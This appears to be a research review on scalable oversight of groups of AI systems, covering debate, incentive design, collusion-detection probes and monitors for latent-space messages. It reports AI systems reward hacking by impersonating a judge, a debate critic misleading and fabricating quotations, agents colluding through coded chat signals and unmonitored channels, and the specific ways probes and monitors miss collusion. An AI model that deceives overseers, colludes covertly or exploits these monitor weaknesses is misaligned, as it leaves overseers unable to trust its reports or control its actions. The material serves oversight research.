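The weakest judges may be more accurate when the AIs collaborate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judge by 6.3 points and lowered that of two stronger ones by 3.7 and 2.8. But an overseer who relies on the AIs' consensus loses the main protection of debate, which is that one of the AIs has a reason to object.

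Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but of these experiments only the self-play one trained its models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training against this judge, the model learned to cheat. Nearly a third of the way through, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

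With a critic in the game, the judge's accuracy at recognising correct solutions held roughly steady for much longer. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers, and did not collapse afterwards. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

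Debate training made one agent's answers more accurate but taught the other agent, the critic, to mislead. The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solutions it was attacking.

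Prover-estimator debate has had a less encouraging trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and training hardly changed the prover. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. That may be right, but their provers often produced subclaims unrelated to the original claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol is flawed or the models were too weak to follow it. They also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

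### What a judge can learn from a debate

Christiano and colleagues expect ELK to remain unsolved even if debate works perfectly. Debaters can teach a judge only what they can explain within ARC's limit on computation, so training could still produce a reporter that simulates a judge who has heard the best debate possible within that limit.

A judge could probably settle a dispute about a predictor's long computation without reading much of it. By the formula in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge would need to read about 43 bits to settle a dispute about one output bit of a trillion-gate computation. But the theorem assumes that the judge and the debaters already agree on what they are computing. In ELK, the owner wants to know about the diamond, so somebody first has to establish which activations mean "diamond". Under ontology mismatch, that may be the hardest part. Debate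 could check a proposed translation step by step, but only if the judge could recognise a correct one.

One objection to ARC's argument is that a debate doesn't have to teach the judge everything. If the vault's AI plans to corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting an unfamiliar fact about transistors, a debater needs to explain only that fact and how the plan uses it. This could take far less effort than giving the judge a full education in physics. But the debater must still be able to put the fact into words, and ARC's AlphaFold comparison suggests that this ability may take a lot of training.

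Kenton and colleagues found a gap of this kind on a small scale. A critic trained on the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A model can thus know that a solution is wrong and fail to convince a judge, even in mathematics, where people and models share the concepts. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent, so the result is not direct evidence that explaining is too demanding. It does show that a debater's knowledge and its ability to persuade can develop at very different speeds.

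ARC's argument therefore remains an objection to debate as a worst-case solution. How much it matters in practice depends on whether models that discover something can also explain it with reasonable effort. Experiments on mathematical problems with known answers cannot settle that question.

### Experts with opposed interests

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, economists studied a similar question about sellers, lobbyists and other interested experts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assumed that experts can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If a seller hides a test result, shrewd buyers assume the worst, so every seller whose result is better than the worst has a reason to publish it. Buyers may then need only one expert to learn the truth.

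A less shrewd decision maker needs competing experts. Suppose at least one informed expert prefers the right choice whenever the decision maker is about to choose wrongly. That expert will produce the missing evidence, and the decision maker will choose as a fully informed person would. Debate creates these opposed interests because one debater always gains from the correct verdict. But the result also requires evidence that the decision maker can verify, and a debater that knows of an undetectable theft may be able to offer the judge only an unsupported claim.

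In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Marco Battaglini considered experts who can say anything without proof. He showed that two experts who both know the facts can still reveal them all, however biased they are, if the decision has more than one dimension and their biases point in different directions.

For example, the owner of a vault has to choose a number of guards, g, and a number of cameras, c. The right numbers are G and C. One AI wants two guards too many, so its loss is

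(g − G − 2)² + (c − C)².

A second AI is biased toward having two cameras too many but has no bias about guards. The owner asks the first AI only about cameras and the second only about guards. Neither AI can influence the number it is biased about, so each does best by answering truthfully.

Directly opposed experts don't meet Battaglini's condition. If one AI wanted two more guards than the owner needs and the other wanted two fewer, the owner would have no unbiased source on the number of guards. The AIs in a zero-sum debate are also directly opposed, so the debate has to rely on evidence that the judge can check. An overseer could instead ask each AI only about matters in which it has no stake, but may not know which matters those are without being able to see what goals training has produced.

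The two experts could also make a deal. If each exaggerates by one in the other's favour, the owner gets one guard and one camera too many, and each AI's loss falls from 4 to 2. Battaglini's result doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that neither expert can gain by lying while the other tells the truth.

### Keeping the agents apart

Deals like this are the main worry about schemes in which AIs check each other. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler proposes keeping the systems' communication, training and objectives separate to address this. Hammond and colleagues point out that his proposal remains largely untested. It probably works better for some schemes than for others.

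The reply is weakest for a reporter that helps a second AI, because the two have a shared interest in succeeding at the same task and must communicate to do it. Designers could still train the two separately, for instance by using a second AI that already understands ordinary language and no longer learns. The reporter would then have less chance to develop a private meaning for "safe", although it could still learn which false answers are useful to that AI.

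Drexler's point about objectives applies better to debate. The two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total, so a deal to stage the debate can't make both better off, and either one could win more by breaking it. But if a single model plays both sides equally often, its average reward is the same whether the debates are genuine or staged. Training works against staged debates by rewarding each role for winning.

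Kenton and colleagues came close to testing such a deal. They told one player to give wrong answers and the other to steer the judge to the wrong conclusion, even if that meant defending wrong answers as correct. Training largely overcame these instructions. The first player went back to solving the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates with the same weak judge. But the second player kept inventing flaws, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a goal learned in training may be harder to override than one written in a prompt.

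Their experiments also suggest that complete separation has a drawback. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the other player gave results no better than training without a critic. They used one model for both debaters, which is about as far from separate training as possible. Developers could give each debater its own weights by using twice the memory, but the two would still have to train against each other if this finding holds more widely.

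## Can probes built for one model be used on a group?

Peer prediction and debate use what agents write. An overseer with access to the models' internals could also put a probe on every agent and combine the readings. The overseer might want to know whether some agents are coordinating, what a particular agent knows, or what the group could infer by pooling its information. Nearly all the published evidence is about coordination, and even in those studies the probes mostly detect something other than coordination.

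### What a transcript can miss

The simplest way to monitor a group of agents is to read their messages, but they may have channels that nobody reads. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi et al., 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to test environments, opened unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party.

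Rose and colleagues used blackjack to test the other danger, hidden signals in messages that the overseer does read. Four agents play at a table, and in half of the 40 games two of them secretly work as a team. One tracks the cards and uses a code they agreed on in private to tell its partner when the odds are good, and the partner bets accordingly. Everyone can read the messages, which look like ordinary chat.

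When Qwen3-32B read the chat as a judge, it caught 1 of the 20 teams, or 3 if the researchers told it about card counting. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5, depended heavily on what it knew in advance:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 had to go on | Teams caught (of 20) | Honest tables flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |
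| Examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

So the chat did contain enough evidence for a strong reader, but only one that already had examples of this kind of cheating.

### Combining the agents' readings

The blackjack games are one tier of a benchmark called NARCBench. Another tier, Core, supplies the training data. In each of its 50 scenarios, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. Two members know that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they have been told to argue for that patient on medical grounds. In a matching control run, all four members have honest instructions.

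The researchers fitted a linear probe that scores each agent higher the more its activations resemble a colluder's. They then tried five ways to reach one verdict on the group of four agents.

- **Peak Suspicion** takes the highest score.
- **Deception Split** takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- **Asymmetry Probe** gives a classifier the Deception Split and the scores' variance, range and average.
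- **Sorted Concatenation** lines up the agents' full activations in order of score, compresses them and trains a classifier on the result.
- **Activation Alignment** ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all six pairs.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 0.0. Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If a tense topic raised every agent's score to between 1.7 and 1.9, Peak Suspicion would still be high, but Deception Split would be close to zero. A weakness of Deception Split is that it assumes exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case, because collusion might show up as one strong signal or several weak ones.

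All five did nearly perfectly on Core. The researchers then applied them, without retraining the probes, to the blackjack games and to a third tier called Transfer, which has six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and recommending stocks. On blackjack, the best technique for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Transfer was harder:

| AUROC on Transfer | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
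|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

These figures are rough because each kind of task has at most six collusion runs per model. The alarms would also perform worse in use than the figures suggest. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hundred honest runs, the best technique on Llama caught only 38 per cent of the collusion in Transfer, and 36 honest runs are too few to measure that false alarm rate well. In groups of eight Qwen agents, the scores on Transfer fell to between 0.42 and 0.74, although the blackjack scores stayed near 1.

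### Told to collude, or decided to?

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. They reused the 50 committee scenarios and ran 2,500 discussions among copies of Qwen3-14B.

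A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they deleted the instructions and the private messages from the agents' context and read the activations again, its AUROC fell to 0.61. This suggests that the probe relied on the deleted text, although the deletion also gave it unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop. The probe also flagged 59 per cent of the cases in which agents had instructions to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option, which is further evidence that it responded to the instructions.

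They found a second problem: NARCBench scores Core discussions after the vote, when the data already includes the outcome. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it.

The decision to collude does leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to separate those who joined from those who refused. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios and 0.73 on the earlier test with the instructions deleted. But it was a weak alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 45 per cent of attempts, and the agents it wrongly flagged most often were coordinating in private for honest reasons.

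The headline scores therefore show that the probes are good at detecting whether a single agent has a secret brief. That is latent knowledge if the overseer can't see the agent's instructions, but the probe doesn't reveal what the brief says. An overseer who wrote the instructions, or can read them, gains little.

A goal that appears in no prompt is a better test. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, so that the goal was in the weights, and gave every agent the same honest prompt. Their probe separated these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, and it did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. But the alarm threshold didn't carry over. With that threshold, the probe flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21 per cent of the groups with honest fine-tuning and 28 per cent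 of those with no fine-tuning. The probe may also have detected the style of the training replies rather than the goal.

Nobody has yet shown that probes reliably detect collusion that agents arrive at by themselves. Rose and colleagues had two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept the agents from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved anyway. The five techniques scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on these rounds. The agents' stated reasons for their verdicts and their later reflections mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds, so Rose and colleagues can't rule out that many agents simply judged badly.

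Mohsin and Rahman reached a different conclusion about the same setting. On episodes released by the people who designed it, their probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counts words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. The two papers used different episodes and different parts of the record, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The disagreement is a reason to read all of a group's messages before concluding that its transcript shows no sign of collusion.

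### Messages that are not in words

Some systems have no complete transcript. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a design in which one agent sends another its last-layer activations, and a small trained component adjusts them for the receiver to use. Developers want this because it is more efficient. One such system reportedly used 50 to 80 per cent fewer tokens than agents exchanging text and ran three to seven times faster. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) distinguishes exchanges meant to convey something from those that only save the receiver from repeating a computation, so an internal state passed between agents is not always a message.

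In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such exchanges and tested it on simulated auctions where some bidders belong to a cartel that tries to keep prices low. The monitor links each internal message to the bid that followed, then checks, in order, whether the message is unusual compared with innocent ones, whether it changed the receiver's bid in a harmful direction, and whether it contains features that innocent messages rarely have. The researchers fitted the monitor only to innocent messages so that it would not depend on examples of past attacks.

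The middle check compares the receiver's bidding with and without the suspect message:

score = max(0, E_q[bid] − E_p[bid]) + 5 × D(p‖q)

Here p is the probability of each possible bid with the message, and q is the probability without it. The first term is the drop in the average bid, and D measures any other change in the probabilities. If a bidder is equally likely to bid 100 or 110 without the message, but bids 100 nine times in ten with it, the average bid falls from 105 to 101. D is about 0.37, so the score is about 4 + 1.8 = 5.8.

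The monitor's AUROC averaged 0.993 when the sender and receiver were the same kind of model and 0.854 when they were different. These averages pool collusion through internal messages with collusion in plain text, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone. In a separate test with up to 100 bidders and only hidden messages, the middle check by itself was perfect, and the other two scored between 0.50 and 0.67. The monitor therefore relies mostly on rerunning the same decision without the message, or at least on having a closely matched case. The hidden message was also a fixed code planted by the researchers, who told the receiver to expect a private signal and work out its intent.

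The monitor can establish that a message lowered a bid without finding out what the message meant. Decoding the sender's state would not fully settle the meaning either, because an overseer could correctly decode a fact that the receiving agent had ignored. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates the information a sender encodes from the information a receiver uses, and tests the difference by altering messages just before they enter the receiver.

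### Recovering who holds what

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, come closest to reading what each member of a group has in mind. They join all the agents' internal states into one long list H and suppose that

H = f(Z)

where Z is a set of hidden factors, which they call "thoughts", and f is an unknown function. Suppose two agents are asked how to get to the airport. One cares about speed and luggage and chooses a car, while the other cares about speed and punctuality and chooses a train. Speed is a shared factor and the other two are private.

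Zheng and colleagues prove that someone who sees only H can sort the factors in this way, under the following conditions:

- The function f is invertible, so the states preserve everything about the factors, and it is twice differentiable.
- The factors' effects vary enough. For each number in H, the derivatives with respect to the factors must, across different cases, span every pattern that its dependencies allow. A related technical condition must hold in the same cases.
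- The observer fits a model that reproduces the distribution of H exactly, with a penalty on the number of links between factors and states.

For any two agents, the observer can then separate the factors they share from those only one of them holds, and can tell which agent's state depends on which factor. The recovered factors come in an arbitrary order and without names. With a single pair, factors in the same group may also stay mixed together, although comparing many pairs can separate more of them.

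An overseer would still have to work out that factor 17 means "speed". The theorem does not solve this translation problem, which ARC considered the hardest. It is also uncertain whether real language models meet the theorem's conditions. The method recovered the factors in artificial data where the researchers knew them. In real models, passing the recovered factors between agents usually improved their answers to mathematics problems. With Qwen3-1.7B, for example, accuracy on one benchmark was 93.0 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for agents fine-tuned to debate in text. This shows that the factors carry useful information, but the researchers had no independent record of what the models were thinking to check them against.

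The theorem also does not cover what the group could infer but no agent has inferred. In the camera and door example, the camera agent's state would depend on the unchanged picture and the door agent's state on the open door. If the theorem's conditions held, an observer could recover both as private factors. The frozen feed would not be a factor, because neither agent had inferred that the feed was frozen. The overseer would have to interpret the two factors and draw that conclusion, just as if the agents had reported their evidence in words.

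A classifier trained on both agents' activations at once, as in Sorted Concatenation, might learn to report the freeze directly. It would need labels from nights when someone had inspected the camera, and it would make the inference itself rather than read it from the agents. That would suit an overseer who only wants the answer. None of these papers tried this, but HiddenBench would be a convenient test because the researchers know which agent has each clue and what the clues together imply.

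### Agents that the overseer cannot open

All these methods need access to the agents' activations. Rose and colleagues list settings where someone has that access: a company running its own agents, safety tests before release, models with public weights, and providers monitoring their own closed models. A group that mixes closed models from several companies fits none of these, because each company can read only its own agents' activations.

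The companies could each run a probe and share only the scores. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only one number per agent, although the companies would have to put their numbers on a common scale and the overseer would have to trust them. Activation Alignment would not work, because different models' activations differ in length and meaning. Rose and colleagues applied a probe built for one model to another by cutting the list of activations to fit. The techniques then scored between 0.55 and 0.74, with very few positive cases. Kaur and colleagues could translate between models, but only by fitting the translation on internal states from both.

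Kaur and colleagues also considered a platform that can access the internals of the agents it hosts but can only give instructions to outside agents. Its interventions brought bids about 35 per cent of the way back to normal when it had internal access to a quarter of the cartel's bidders, and 93 per cent when it had access to three quarters. Some of this gain follows from the method, because the researchers replaced the accessible agents' decisions with reruns of the same decisions without the collusion.

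For closed models, Zheng and colleagues suggest replacing activations with a numerical summary of what the agents write. They haven't tested this, and it would miss anything an agent knew but never expressed.

Partial access is a bigger obstacle to finding out what a group could infer than to catching collusion. If an overseer can probe only two of four agents, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of two colluders is 5 in 6, and one high score may be enough to flag collusion. If a fact is split between two of the four agents, the overseer must probe both, and the chance of choosing both is 1 in 6.
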